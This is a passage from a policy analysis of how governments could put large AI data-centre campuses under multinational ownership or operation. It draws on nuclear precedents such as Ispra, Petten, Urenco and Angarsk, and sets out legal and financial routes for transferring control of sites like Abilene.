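The consultants' worry about ignorant inspectors therefore applies to AI, at least for now, and is the best current argument for joint operation. Engineers from several countries who schedule the jobs, read the code and hold the passwords don't need to infer from network traffic what the chips are doing. They could keep a campus running when outside inspectors might have to insist on turning it off.

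This advantage belongs to whoever runs the machines, so a treaty body that bought a campus and left the old company to operate it would know little more than an inspector. For this reason, Barnard and colleagues wanted the Authority to do its own research and run its own plants. They also wanted it to choose designs that were easy to audit. A body that took over an existing campus would instead inherit a layout chosen for speed, and would have to search the site for hidden connections before it could trust its own logs.

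Joint staff would not remove the need for verification either. The Chinese and US governments would each want to know that the other's engineers had not secretly added a job to the queue. The engineers could watch each other, as the two inspectors in the MIRI draft would, but with far better access. That access would also increase the risk of leaks, whereas the sealed environment in the verification scheme is meant to reveal only the agreed result. States should therefore prefer joint operators if they care more about catching cheats than about protecting their methods. Otherwise, they should prefer inspectors with good tools, if those tools ever work.

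A joint body might also find it easier to recruit than an inspectorate would. An AI inspector who spends the day checking other people's training code has much the same dull job that the consultants described in 1946. A joint laboratory with its own large campus could offer researchers something to build, though it would still have to compete with AI companies on pay.

### Whether rivalry would end

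Under supervision, owners would keep competing up to the treaty's limit, and each government would wonder whether the other's companies were slightly over it. In that sense, the consultants' point about rivalry holds for AI.

Joint ownership of a few campuses would leave most of that competition in place. The 1946 Authority was supposed to take over everything dangerous, from mines to laboratories, and that monopoly would have ended the race. If a treaty converted Colossus 2 and New Carlisle but let companies train slightly smaller models elsewhere, the race would continue just below the cap. The argument therefore supports a complete ban on rival work, such as MAGIC's, much better than conversion alone. Governments would also compete within a joint body over what the shared campus trains and who gets the results, though at least they would all see the outcome.

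### Sites that nobody has declared

A state that wanted to break the treaty would probably use a site it had never declared, as Iraq mostly did, rather than a campus where foreigners work. Joint ownership of the declared campuses does little directly to prevent that.

Joint ownership would still provide the "red light", but a cap on facility size would provide it without any change of owner. Any campus above the cap that was neither converted nor specially exempt would be a violation simply by existing, whether the declared campuses belonged to a joint body or to supervised companies. A gigawatt site is also hard to hide from satellites. The cap would give no such signal about smaller sites, which would be legal to own but could still be used to break a strict limit on training.

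In 1946 the consultants planned to detect secret plants by controlling uranium. AI chips are the obvious counterpart to uranium, but the Authority hoped to control uranium before many countries had mined much of it, while ordinary businesses already use millions of AI chips. If 1% of the world's 20 million chips went missing and each were as fast as an H100, a state that gathered them in one place could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about three months at a third of peak speed. Tracking chips, as Plan A proposes, would address this risk without requiring governments to own a campus.

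Joint ownership could help a little in detecting and preventing secret projects. A body that ran its own campus would know which parts, engineers and power contracts a secret one would need. It would also need fewer inspectors at the declared sites and could send the rest to look for undeclared ones. A host government would find it harder to use a lawful campus as cover for a secret project next door, as Iraq did at its Tuwaitha nuclear site.

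### An experiment that could decide it

Governments could test the disagreement about declared sites by giving a skilled team full control of a cluster of several thousand chips and telling it to train a forbidden model without being noticed. One group of inspectors would have only the network recorders, the sealed environment and the right to demand records. A second group would work as joint operators, with a say in every job. The organisers would have to run the tests many times, with new tricks each time, and publish the failures.

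If the inspectors caught nearly every attempt large enough to matter without learning any secrets, there would be little case for joint ownership as a safeguard at declared sites, and a treaty could let SpaceXAI keep its campus. If the operators reliably caught attempts that the inspectors missed, advocates of joint control would be right, but the result would show the value of controlling operations rather than ownership. If both groups failed, the remaining choices would be to refit the campus with chips that cannot train models or to switch it off.

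No such experiment could settle the question of undeclared sites. To do that, governments would need to try to locate a large random sample of the chips that factories have sold. If 1% or 2% stayed missing, a secret project might have all the chips it needed, regardless of who owned the declared campuses.

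## What happened when national nuclear sites passed to multinational bodies

No government has put a 

site for AI chips under multinational control, but several have handed a nuclear site to a joint body or let foreign states buy a share in the site. The treaties show what each host gave up and kept.

The clearest case is a research centre at Ispra, in northern Italy. In 1959 the Italian government agreed to transfer the whole centre, including its reactor, to the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom). The six members of the Coal and Steel Community had founded Euratom two years earlier to develop nuclear power together.

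### Why Euratom took over an existing centre

Euratom's treaty called for a joint research centre and a first research programme that had to finish by the end of 1962. According to Gerlini's *Nuclear Settlers in a European Land* (2024), Jules Guéron, the French chemist who directed Euratom's research, thought building a centre from scratch would take too long and wanted a member state to hand over an existing one. The same reasoning favours converting Colossus 2 over ordering chips for a new site.

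Guéron's choice of centres depended partly on which ones governments would give up. He ruled out Saclay, near Paris, because it was too large for Euratom's budget and too closely tied to French nuclear weapons. He hoped for Grenoble, but France broke off talks after Charles de Gaulle, who disliked supranational bodies, returned to power. West Germany declined to give up Karlsruhe. That left Ispra, which Guéron accepted "for want of anything better".

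Ispra had a small, standard research reactor that Italy had bought from an American company. Giving up the site was still a sacrifice for Italy, which had no other nuclear research centre and spent 40% of its nuclear budget on Ispra. Most Italian newspaper articles opposed the transfer.

### What Italy signed

Italy made the centre and about 160 hectares of land available for 99 years, at a rent of one unit of account (one US dollar) a year. The terms are in the Senato della Repubblica's *Approvazione ed esecuzione dell'Accordo fra il Governo italiano e la Commissione europea* (1960), the bill that put the agreement before the Italian parliament.

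Control passed in stages. On the 181st day after the agreement took effect, the Euratom Commission, the Community's executive, would take over management under a director it chose. Italian staff would run the reactor itself for two more years. For at least four years, a committee of three Italians and three Euratom representatives would plan the reactor's experiments, giving priority to Italian experiments.

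Italian employees could transfer to Euratom only if they, the Italian nuclear research committee and the Euratom Commission all agreed. Italy could therefore keep its best people, and Euratom could turn down the rest.

Euratom promised to spend $40 million on the Ispra centre by the end of 1962, including $16 million for running costs. Italy contributed $15 million, of which $6 million was the value of what already stood on the site and the rest was for new buildings.

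Italian law still applied on the site, but the police could enter only at the Commission's request or with its consent. The state could not search, requisition or expropriate the site without permission from the European Court of Justice. Italian officials could visit to check safety measures if the Commission accepted the individuals chosen.

Italy's ministers insisted that they were gaining a European centre, not giving away an Italian one. They noted that Italy had to pay 23% of Euratom's research budget wherever the centre was, and that if it was at Ispra, Euratom would spend its $40 million in Italy. Santero (1960), in *Relazione della Commissione permanente (Affari Esteri)*, recommended approval on similar grounds. But some members of the Senate's finance committee doubted the financial benefits and would have preferred a joint centre separate from Ispra.

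Guéron had also wanted a condition that a country transferring its centre would not build a new national one for at least five years without Euratom's approval. The signed agreement instead recorded Italy's intention to step up its own research.

### Ispra after the handover

Euratom took over on 1 March 1961, almost two years after the signing. Ratification alone took a year. Euratom's first researchers found offices without chairs, because Italian colleagues leaving for other national centres had taken the furniture. Italy had promised 1,500 flats by the end of 1961 but fell far short, so the centre booked hotel rooms.

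These troubles passed. By the end of 1961 the centre had 960 staff, more than planned, and Gerlini found no unusual conflict when the Italian research groups merged into the international ones in 1962. According to Sogin's *Ispra-1 reactor*, Euratom took charge of the reactor on 1 March 1963, exactly two years after the handover. Ispra was then fully under the control of Euratom, which answered to six states.

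The governments then disagreed about what the joint centre should do, and Euratom's research programmes needed their unanimous approval. Ispra's main project was Orgel, a European design for a power reactor. Electricity companies increasingly preferred American designs, and the governments abandoned Orgel at the end of the 1960s. After 1967 they could not agree on a new five-year programme, so they kept the joint centre going with short-term budgets until 1973, the year the Ispra-1 reactor shut down.

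The European Union still uses the Ispra site under the 1959 agreement, according to the Joint Research Centre's *JRC Ispra Site Environmental Legal Statement*. Joint control has therefore lasted more than sixty years, although the ambition behind it was gone within ten. The centre now does research and gives scientific advice for EU policy. Sogin, an Italian state company, has taken ownership of the old reactor and will dismantle it, according to World Nuclear News's *Sogin takes on research reactor for decommissioning*.

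### Petten and the return of national money

The Dutch government made a similar bargain in 1961 for the High Flux Reactor at Petten. The agreement, *Overeenkomst tussen het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden en de Europese Gemeenschap voor Atoomenergie* (Tractatenblad, 1961), gave Euratom two 99-year leases at one guilder a year each, one for the reactor and its land and the other for about 25 hectares for new laboratories.

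A Dutch institute, Reactor Centrum Nederland, had to complete the nearly finished reactor and start it up at its own expense, then run it for four years and cover Euratom's liability to third parties. Euratom chose the experiments, on the advice of a committee with three members from each side. Dutch experiments had priority for those four years, but the institute had to pay for its reactor time at the general rate.

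Dutch organisations have operated the reactor throughout. NRG, a successor of the institute, runs it today and holds its licence. Euratom held the lease, but when the reactor closed for independent assessments in 2002, Euratom still needed the Dutch regulator's agreement to restart it. The reactor restarted with the "full agreement of the Dutch safety authority", according to CORDIS's *JRC high flux reactor restarted*.

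Most member states also stopped paying for the reactor's research programme. The Netherlands contributed €26.7 million and France €1.2 million for 2020 to 2023, according to *Council Decision (Euratom) 2020/960* (Council of the European Union, 2020). The same two countries are paying for all of the four-year programme that began in January 2024, under a later decision (Council of the European Union, 2025).

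The reactor has remained useful and supplies a large share of Europe's medical isotopes, but its multinational status is now mostly a formality. Its other partners lost interest, so the Netherlands did not have to seize anything. The reactor's planned replacement, Pallas, is a Dutch project.

### Owning the fuel without controlling its use

Euratom also owns nuclear fuel, at least formally. Article 86 of its treaty makes "special fissile materials", chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, Euratom's property. This covers material that a private company has made or imported, but not material for military use. Article 87 gives whoever lawfully holds the material an unlimited right to use and consume it, subject to safeguards and the treaty's other rules.

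A power company can burn uranium that belongs to Euratom without asking Euratom each time. Ownership gives Euratom so little control that ending it in Britain changed almost nothing. When Britain left Euratom, Euratom gave up its ownership of the fissile material on British soil, including more than 100 tonnes of civil plutonium, and the material stayed in the same stores.

If a treaty applied this formula to AI chips, an international body could own every chip at Colossus 2, and SpaceXAI could still use them to train any model the treaty's other rules allowed.

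Article 83 gives Euratom a stronger power. If a company breaks the safeguards rules, the Commission can withdraw its nuclear material or place the company under outside administration for up to four months. The Commission and the host state choose the administrator together. In 1990 the Commission used this power against a privately owned fuel factory at Lingen, in West Germany, which had shipped uranium to the United States without recording it. The company challenged the decision in court and lost.

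This is a rare example of a joint body taking temporary charge of a private plant without buying it. However, the host state cooperated, and the company had made a mistake rather than defied its government.

### Two pay scales at one machine

In 1978 Euratom's members set up a joint undertaking, a legal entity for shared projects, to build the fusion machine JET (Joint European Torus). JET was built at Culham, England, beside a UK Atomic Energy Authority laboratory. Its host supplied land, services and many of the staff, as the host of an AI campus would, although JET was a new machine rather than a converted national one.

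Under JET's statutes, staff supplied by the British authority stayed on its payroll. The Commission employed most of the others as temporary European officials and paid them much more for similar work. British staff challenged the difference and lost in 1987, when the European Court of Justice accepted that the authority's special position as host organisation justified it. In 1996 a lower EU court ruled that this position no longer justified the difference, and in 2004 the same court ordered the Commission to compensate former staff.

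Research at JET continued despite the dispute, and in 1997 the machine produced a record 16 megawatts of fusion power. When the joint undertaking ended in 1999, the British authority took over the machine and ran it for European researchers until the end of 2023. The authority is now dismantling it.

Pay would be a bigger problem at an AI campus, where the existing engineers may earn far more than any international official. If a treaty body paid its own recruits on a civil-service scale and kept the company's engineers on company pay, the recruits would be the ones with a grievance, the reverse of what happened at Culham. If it matched company pay, member governments would have to explain the salaries to their parliaments.

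### Three governments and the centrifuge

Uranium enrichment is a closer match for frontier AI because the technology is commercially valuable, secret and dangerous. By the late 1960s Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany were each developing gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed. They decided to pool their work.

A British minister told parliament in December 1969 that one joint company would own and operate the uranium enrichment plants and another would design and build them (Hansard, 1969). The first plants would be at Capenhurst in England and Almelo in the Netherlands. Both sites already had national nuclear work, but most of the planned capacity had not yet been built. The enrichment company, later known as Urenco, was therefore partly a conversion of national sites and partly a new business.

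The three governments signed the Treaty of Almelo on 4 March 1970. Its text, in the UK government's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (1971), creates a Joint Committee with one vote for each state and a rule of unanimity. The committee decides on:

- safeguards and secrecy rules;
- the sites of major installations;
- transfers of the technology to other countries;
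- exports of equipment and enriched uranium;
- changes to the make-up of the joint companies.

The companies must carry out the committee's directives. The governments also promised not to exploit the centrifuge commercially outside the partnership. A government that wanted a new research programme for commercial purposes had to offer it to the joint companies first, and could go ahead alone only if the companies had not accepted within four months.

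The three countries have joint custody over exports and technology. No member may lawfully send centrifuges or enriched uranium outside the three countries unless the other two agree. Control over daily production is looser, because managers run the plants as a business and the committee does not approve each batch. The treaty forbids the companies to make weapons-grade uranium for use in weapons.

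The veto let one member delay a sale in the late 1970s, when Urenco wanted to supply enriched uranium to Brazil. The Dutch parliament demanded stricter conditions on the plutonium that Brazil's reactors would produce, and the dispute held up the deal until the Dutch government gave way in 1978. By then its partners had begun to look for capacity outside the Netherlands, and West Germany got its own Urenco plant at Gronau in 1985. If a member uses its veto too often, the others may build the next plant elsewhere.

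Since 1981 any member has been free to leave with a year's notice. None has, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement between the Kingdom of the Netherlands, the Federal Republic of Germany* lists no end date. The British and Dutch states each own a third of Urenco, and the German energy companies RWE and E.ON share the remaining third. Urenco has lasted better than Euratom's research centres, probably because it sells something customers want, so its members don't have to agree every few years on a reason to fund it.

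### How A. Q. Khan got the designs

Urenco's worst failure was an early leak of centrifuge technology. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam engineering firm in 1972 that was a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner. In the autumn of 1974 he spent about two weeks at Almelo, helping to translate secret German centrifuge documents into Dutch. He went home to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and a list of suppliers.

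Pakistan used centrifuge designs that A. Q. Khan had taken to enrich uranium for its nuclear weapons. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The first centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant were derived from those designs.

The joint project was partly to blame for the leak, because German documents would not have needed translation at Almelo if the Germans had worked alone. Pooling the work put one country's secrets within reach of another country's subcontractors. But Khan also had access to Dutch designs through his ordinary job, and the firm's security was poor. A purely national Dutch programme could have lost those designs in the same way.

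The treaty had a common secrecy policy and a committee that had to approve every transfer of technology, but neither stopped one employee, Khan, who could read the documents and leave with their contents. Model weights stolen from an AI campus would be easier to use. Khan needed factories, foreign parts and several years to turn drawings into enriched uranium, whereas someone who stole a finished model's weights would need only enough chips to run it.

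### Shares in Angarsk

In 2007 Russia set up the International Uranium Enrichment Centre at Angarsk, in Siberia, to offer foreign states a stake without showing them the technology. Kazakhstan was the first partner, and Armenia and Ukraine joined later. Each of the three acquired 10% of the shares, and Russia's state nuclear industry kept 70%.

Shareholders in the centre can buy enrichment services and receive dividends, but they get no access to the centrifuges. The centre does not own the plant, which remains under Russian control and enriches uranium under contract. The French-led consortium Eurodif likewise gave most of its foreign shareholders fuel but no enrichment know-how.

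Angarsk also stores 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which Russia has agreed to supply at the IAEA's request if a country loses its normal supply for political reasons. This gives the IAEA a claim on the uranium, though Russia would still have to let the shipment leave.

The Angarsk arrangement protects secrets well but provides almost no joint control, since Russia can outvote the other shareholders and runs the plant by itself. Ukraine's 10% stake gave it no influence over Russia when the two countries went to war. An AI campus on this model would sell shares and computing time to foreign governments while the host country decided what to train, so it would not count as converted to multinational control.

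### A joint plant that went back to Belgium

Eurochemic passed from multinational to national control. Twelve European governments agreed in December 1957 to build a joint plant at Mol, in Belgium, that would extract plutonium and uranium from used reactor fuel. Spain joined soon after. The plant started work in 1966 and trained specialists from across western Europe.

By then, several members were building their own reprocessing plants. France had one at La Hague, West Germany was planning one at Karlsruhe, and Britain, which had not joined Eurochemic, offered reprocessing cheaply. Eurochemic was too small to compete, and its shareholders had little reason to send it business. It stopped reprocessing fuel at the end of 1974.

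Belgium agreed in 1978 to take over the site, and the Belgian company Belgoprocess did so in the mid-1980s. The government considered restarting the plant but decided against it in 1986. Belgium also took on the radioactive waste, with a contribution from the other members, and Belgoprocess still manages waste there.

Eurochemic's members, unlike Urenco's, had never promised to stop competing with the joint company. A joint AI campus would be in the same position if its members could keep building their own sites just below the cap. Within a few years those sites might have newer chips than the joint campus, and governments would ask why they were still paying for it.

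### The experts who recommended conversion

In 2004, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked an international group of experts to consider multinational control of the nuclear fuel cycle. Converting national plants became official advice the following year. Glaser (2009), in *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, attributes the debate largely to fear that more countries would acquire enrichment and reprocessing plants.

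The group's report, *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (IAEA, 2005), suggested five approaches, ranging from long-term commercial contracts and supply guarantees to new joint plants. Nuclear Engineering International summarised the third as promoting the "voluntary conversion of existing facilities", with the participation of states inside and outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

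Conversion appealed to the experts because it would add international oversight without adding capacity. Its drawbacks included the difficulty of running a plant internationally and the risk that foreign partners would pick up sensitive knowledge. In *Which Way Forward For Multilateral Approaches*, the group's chairman, Bruno Pellaud (2005), wrote that governments had studied similar schemes four times between 1975 and 1987 and had usually found them technically feasible, but that all had failed for political, technical and economic reasons.

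No state has put an existing enrichment plant under genuine joint control since the report. Angarsk came closest, but Russia kept control of the plant. Governments adopted the supply guarantees instead, including the reserve at Angarsk and an IAEA fuel bank in Kazakhstan, which received its uranium in 2019. A fuel bank is much easier to agree on because donors pay for it once and no state has to give up a plant.

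The scheme was voluntary, which explains much of this. Owners of enrichment plants had no reason to volunteer, and countries without plants suspected that the scheme was meant to stop them from building any. A facility cap would give owners of oversized AI campuses a reason to convert them, because they would otherwise have to shrink them or switch them off.

### A consortium for Iran

Iran offered foreign partners a share in its enrichment programme as early as 2005, without success. In the spring of 2025, during talks that Oman mediated, the United States proposed settling the dispute over Iran's enrichment through a regional consortium that might include Iran and Gulf Arab states.

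The United States and Iran disagreed about where the consortium would enrich uranium. According to press reports, the American proposal would have let Iran continue low-level enrichment for a time, but Iran would have had to stop once the consortium began to supply fuel from elsewhere. Iran was willing to consider partners only if enrichment continued on its own soil. Putting Natanz under the control of several states would have converted a national site to multinational control, whereas the American proposal would have replaced Natanz with a plant outside Iran.

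Israel attacked Iran in June, before the negotiators had resolved this. Negotiators discussed the consortium again in February 2026, and war again interrupted the talks.

Both sides had a reasonable fear. A consortium plant in Iran would have left trained staff and working machines within the Iranian government's reach, while a plant abroad would have left Iran dependent on neighbours it distrusted. In a negotiation over AI campuses, the United States would want the converted sites to stay on its own soil, as Iran did. China could cite the American position on Natanz against this.

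### The six cases and the fuel rule compared

The table sorts the terms by the six rights that can be transferred at an AI campus. For nuclear sites, the equivalent of a right to computing time is a right to use the reactor or buy the site's product.

| Site | What was transferred | What stayed with the host | Why the host agreed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ispra | Operating control; use of the reactor; part of jurisdiction | Title to the land; general law; priority for its experiments at first | Prestige and Euratom's spending | Joint control lasted; the reactor project failed |
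| Petten | A long lease; choice of experiments; use of the reactor | Title to the land; daily operation; licensing | Shared costs and a European centre | Still useful, but mainly Dutch in money and staff |
| JET (new machine) | Operating control and use, until 1999 | Jurisdiction; employment of British staff | A leading project next to its own laboratory | Scientific success; long pay dispute; machine passed to Britain |
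| Urenco's plants | Joint custody of technology and exports; shared title and returns | Jurisdiction; physical possession | Shared costs and a larger market | Commercial success; serious theft |
| Angarsk | Minority shares; right to buy enrichment; some returns | Title to the plant; operating control; technology; jurisdiction | Customers and diplomatic credit | Secrets safe; no joint control |
| Eurochemic (return to host) | Title and operating control, back to Belgium | Jurisdiction throughout | Hopes of restarting the plant | Never restarted; Belgium manages the waste |
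| Civil nuclear fuel in Euratom | Title | Use, returns and most of jurisdiction | Common safeguards and supply | Works, thanks to inspection |

### What carries over to an AI campus

Urenco's committee is the arrangement that applies most directly to AI campuses. Two or more governments could require unanimous approval for every large training run, release of model weights and removal of chips, and leave other decisions to managers, whether a state or a company owned the site. Unlike Urenco's, this committee would also have to control the site's daily output, because one forbidden training run could do more harm than one wrongly enriched batch of uranium that never leaves the plant.

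A host can also lease out a site, keeping the land but handing over control of what happens there for decades, as Italy did at Ispra and the Netherlands at Petten. But those governments were leasing out public property and could charge a token rent of a dollar or a guilder. SpaceXAI's shareholders would expect rent closer to the market rate. None of these joint bodies had to buy out an unwilling private owner.

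A slow handover of staff would work less well for AI. Italy's operators ran their reactor for two years after the transfer, and the Dutch planned for theirs to stay for four. This did little harm because a research reactor changes slowly. The Colossus 2 AI campus went from cleared land to about 440,000 processors in some sixteen months. If its present staff stayed in sole charge for two years, they could train several generations of models before the joint operators took over. Italy and the Netherlands also secured priority for their own experiments. Giving an AI campus's host state the same priority would be even more harmful than a slow handover, unless the other states could veto each run.

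The largest difference is that the nuclear hosts gave up less than the owners of AI campuses would. Ispra's existing facilities were worth $6 million in 1959, perhaps $65 million in today's money, and Colossus 2 has cost more than 500 times as much. Ispra was not at the frontier either. France kept Saclay, and Angarsk is the smallest of Russia's four enrichment plants. Governments have shared sites that were small, unfinished or in need of partners, while a facility cap would apply only to the largest AI campuses, which their owners least want to share. Urenco's founders pooled an advanced technology, but each had a similar programme and none had yet built a large plant.

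Chips also lose their value much faster than reactors. Euratom could use the reactor at Petten for sixty years, but an AI campus needs new chips every few years to stay near the frontier. The members of a joint campus would have to agree repeatedly on purchases worth tens of billions of dollars, and Euratom's governments could not agree on a research programme after ten years. The members might not mind falling behind, provided that nobody else was allowed to move ahead.

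That depends on the condition Guéron failed to get. Italy built up a new national centre near Rome while Euratom was settling in at Ispra. A host that handed over an AI campus could likewise copy the model weights, keep its best engineers and spend the compensation on newer chips at several sites below the cap.

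## How ownership and operation could be transferred

When Italy handed over Ispra, its government could sign for the whole site. At a large AI campus, one company may own the buildings, another may own the chips, and a third may use the chips. A joint body would have to work out which of these companies it needs to replace.

### Who holds what at Abilene

OpenAI's Stargate campus at Abilene, Texas, is a useful example because much of it is already running and the companies involved have announced many of their deals. In October 2024 the developer, Crusoe, formed a $3.4 billion joint venture with the investment firms Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure to build the first 200 MW or so (Crusoe 2024). The buildings stand on the campus of a fourth company, Lancium.

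JPMorgan Chase arranged a $2.3 billion construction loan for this phase, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025). Four months later, lenders led by JPMorgan provided another $7.1 billion for the second phase of the planned 1.2-gigawatt site, according to Commercial Observer's *JP Morgan Chase Lends $7B on Oracle-Leased Texas Data Center Development* (2025).

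OpenAI owns neither the buildings nor the chips. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, relaying a press report, writes that Oracle has a 15-year lease on the site, pays for the Nvidia chips and rents them to OpenAI. As a cloud company, Oracle presumably also runs the servers day to day.

The table lists the holders under these deals, some of which may have changed since 2025.

| Layer | Holder | Does a joint body need it to control the site? |
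|---|---|---|
| Land | Probably Lancium | No |
| Buildings | Joint venture of Crusoe, Blue Owl funds and Primary Digital | No |
| Debt on the buildings | Lenders under JPMorgan | No, but the lenders may have to agree |
| Power contracts | Not confirmed | It needs a secure supply, not the contracts themselves |
| Lease on the buildings | Oracle | Yes, or permission to operate under it |
| Chips | Oracle | It needs control of them; title is optional |
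| Right to use the chips | OpenAI | Yes, at least for large training runs |
| Model weights | OpenAI, for its own models | Only if it wants to run or restrict those models |

A joint body that wants control should therefore replace the tenant and leave the landlord alone.

Owning an AI campus may give the owner little control over how it is used. At Meta's Hyperion campus, which is still under construction in Louisiana, Blue Owl's funds own 80% of the joint venture and Meta owns 20%. The partners are paying about $27 billion for the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025). Meta will lease the whole campus for an initial four years and can extend the lease. A treaty body that bought Blue Owl's stake would own most of Hyperion but have no say in what Meta trains there.

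Lenders would be harder to ignore than landlords because Oracle's rent repays the construction loans at Abilene, and loans of this kind often let the bank demand its money back if the main tenant changes. JPMorgan would want to know whether a new international body could pay rent for 15 years. Member governments could reassure it with a guarantee. Meta did something similar at Hyperion, promising the joint venture a capped payment if Meta leaves within the first 16 years of operation and certain conditions are met. Fortune (2025) reports that BlackRock then bought more than $3 billion of the venture's bonds.

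Whoever can cut power to the campus at the substation can stop every job on it. But they can't use this control to stop one training run while the rest of the site continues to serve customers, or to choose what runs.

### Five routes

The next table shows how five transfer routes would work at Abilene. The speeds are rough estimates and assume that the joint body already exists. The United States keeps jurisdiction under every route unless a separate agreement changes that. Countries could add joint custody to any route.

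| Route | Rights that move | Who must consent | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated purchase | Title to the chips, operating control, computing time, returns | Oracle, OpenAI, the landlord, the US government, probably the lenders | About a year |
| Compulsory purchase and assignment | The same, but through the host state | Congress, the US administration and the joint body | Days or weeks, once a law is in place |
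| Long lease | Operating control, computing time, some of the returns | Oracle, OpenAI, the landlord, the US government, probably the lenders | Several months |
| Shares in a joint company | Part of the title and returns; operating control only if the company's rules provide for it | Oracle, OpenAI, the landlord, the US government, the other shareholders, probably the lenders | One to two years |
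| Contract for all computing time | Computing time | Oracle and OpenAI; the US government could block it | Weeks to months |

In a negotiated purchase, the joint body would buy the servers, take over Oracle's lease and pay OpenAI to give up its contract. At Epoch AI's cost figures, the servers and networks for the 824 MW now at Abilene would have cost about $21 billion new. Even under a facility cap, Oracle could move its chips to smaller sites, so it would be unlikely to accept less than their value there minus the cost of moving them. Washington could also veto the sale, because it can block foreign takeovers of American businesses on security grounds. Both sides would have a reason to hurry, because a year of negotiation might use up a fifth of the chips' useful life.

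Compulsory purchase does not require the owners' consent. Under a fast federal procedure, the US government gets title to land as soon as it deposits its estimate of just compensation with a court, which can settle the final price later. The procedure could cover Oracle's lease, because a lease is an interest in land, but it would not cover servers. Congress would probably have to pass a law for those, which could take much longer than the transfer itself.

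The interval between the taking and the assignment is awkward because the US government would hold the chips, the lease and perhaps the model weights without a partner. Other governments would be wise to have the assignment signed before the taking, so that both take effect at the same moment.

A long lease would follow the example of Ispra and Petten, but 99 years is far too long for AI chips. Oracle's own lease on the buildings runs for 15 years, so it can't sublet them for longer than that. The joint body would need a long agreement for the buildings and a shorter one for the chips, with a rule on who buys the next generation of chips. If Oracle alone could decide when to replace them, it could let the joint campus fall behind while it equipped its own smaller sites.

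Converting equity into shares of a joint company needs the least cash. The owners put the site into a new company and receive part of its shares. In Hyperion, a private example, Meta contributed land and half-finished construction to the joint venture, as Capacity reports, and Blue Owl's funds took the larger stake. Several governments could take Blue Owl's place. They would have to make sure that the new company owned or controlled the chips, which the Hyperion venture apparently doesn't, and that the new company's rules required more than one state's consent to a large training run. Agreeing on what the owners' contribution is worth would be the slow part.

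Buying all of a campus's computing time is the quickest route because no property has to be transferred. At Abilene, a joint body could replace OpenAI as Oracle's customer. This would not convert the campus if Oracle could still run other jobs on the machines. If the contract banned all other work and inspectors could check, the joint body would in effect choose what runs for as long as Oracle honored the contract. However, Oracle's staff would still have physical access to the chips.

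The computing contract would still be a sensible temporary measure. States could sign one as soon as a cap took effect and use the following year to negotiate a purchase of the chips.

### What kind of body could sign the lease

A treaty organisation, such as CERN or the International Atomic Energy Agency, is created by an agreement between states. It usually has immunity from the host's courts and taxes, and the host's police may not enter its premises without permission. This arrangement would suit a campus where Chinese engineers work in Texas. But a treaty organisation is slow to create. Ratification of the Ispra agreement alone took a year, and the United States would need either the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or a law passed by both houses. Immunity can also put off business partners. A landlord who can't sue a tenant for unpaid rent will want the tenant to waive its immunity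 for commercial disputes or accept arbitration.

In 2009 the EU created a legal form, the European research infrastructure consortium (ERIC), that lets states share a research facility without writing a new treaty each time. The European Commission sets up an ERIC by a decision at the members' request. The ERIC then has legal personality throughout the EU and is exempt from some taxes. The European Spallation Source, a neutron laboratory in Sweden, is an ERIC. Only states and intergovernmental organisations can be members, and an ERIC's main task must be non-commercial.

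A European Research Infrastructure Consortium (ERIC) could run a research campus in Europe but would be a poor owner for the Abilene campus. EU members and countries associated with the EU's research programmes must hold most of the votes, so the United States would have a permanent minority of votes over a campus on its own territory. American courts would have no particular reason to recognise the ERIC's privileges. An ERIC's main work must also be non-commercial, which is hard to claim for a campus that serves paying customers.

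The third form is an ordinary company backed by a treaty, which is roughly how Urenco works. The company can sign a lease, borrow from JPMorgan, pay engineers market salaries and go to court. The treaty sets up the committee of governments and grants whatever privileges the company needs. States could register such a company within days, and it could begin talks with Oracle while their parliaments considered the treaty.

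This third form looks best for Abilene. Its weakness is that the host's ordinary law still governs anything the treaty doesn't cover. The treaty would have to explicitly address export controls and visas for foreign staff, because the company wouldn't be under joint control in practice if its Chinese engineers couldn't enter the country.

### How European states already share computers

European governments already jointly own supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, based in Luxembourg. Its members are the EU, more than thirty states and some private associations. Its 2021 regulation, available on EUR-Lex, gives it legal personality in every EU country and the right to buy and sell property, and extends the EU's privileges and immunities to it and its staff. The undertaking is due to last until the end of 2033.

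A national host, such as a research centre, houses each computer and operates it under a hosting agreement. EU law governs the agreement, and disputes go to the EU's Court of Justice. The Joint Undertaking isn't liable for damage the host causes in operating the computer.

The division of ownership and use depends on the type of computer:

- For the most powerful machines, the Joint Undertaking is the sole owner. The EU pays up to half the cost of buying and running them and gets a matching share of the access time, which can't exceed 50%.
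- For mid-range machines, the Joint Undertaking and public bodies in the host country, or in a group of countries, own the computer together. The EU's limit is 35% for both cost and time.
- In both cases the rest of the time goes to the state or states that paid the remainder. If several did, they decide among themselves how to split it.

Germany's Jupiter, one of the supercomputers in the plan for bridge powers, belongs to the first group. The Joint Undertaking owns it, but German staff run it at a German research centre.

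The EU may use up to a fifth of its share of computing time for commercial customers, at market prices. It can also request direct access in an emergency or for security and defence purposes, and the executive director must grant it. This is the closest the EU comes to directing what runs on a particular day.

The governing board may transfer one of the most powerful machines to its host, sell it or have it dismantled, but no sooner than five years after the machine passes its acceptance test. A host that takes it over pays its remaining value. Mid-range machines pass to the host once they are fully written off, and the host again pays any remaining value. The EU adopted a similar five-year rule for AI-optimised supercomputers, according to EU Reporter.

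A rule that transfers ownership to the host does no harm when the machine is an ageing research computer. At an oversized AI campus, however, the host would own outright five-year-old chips that together still exceed the cap. States copying the EuroHPC model would need to keep the old chips under joint custody or distribute them among smaller sites.

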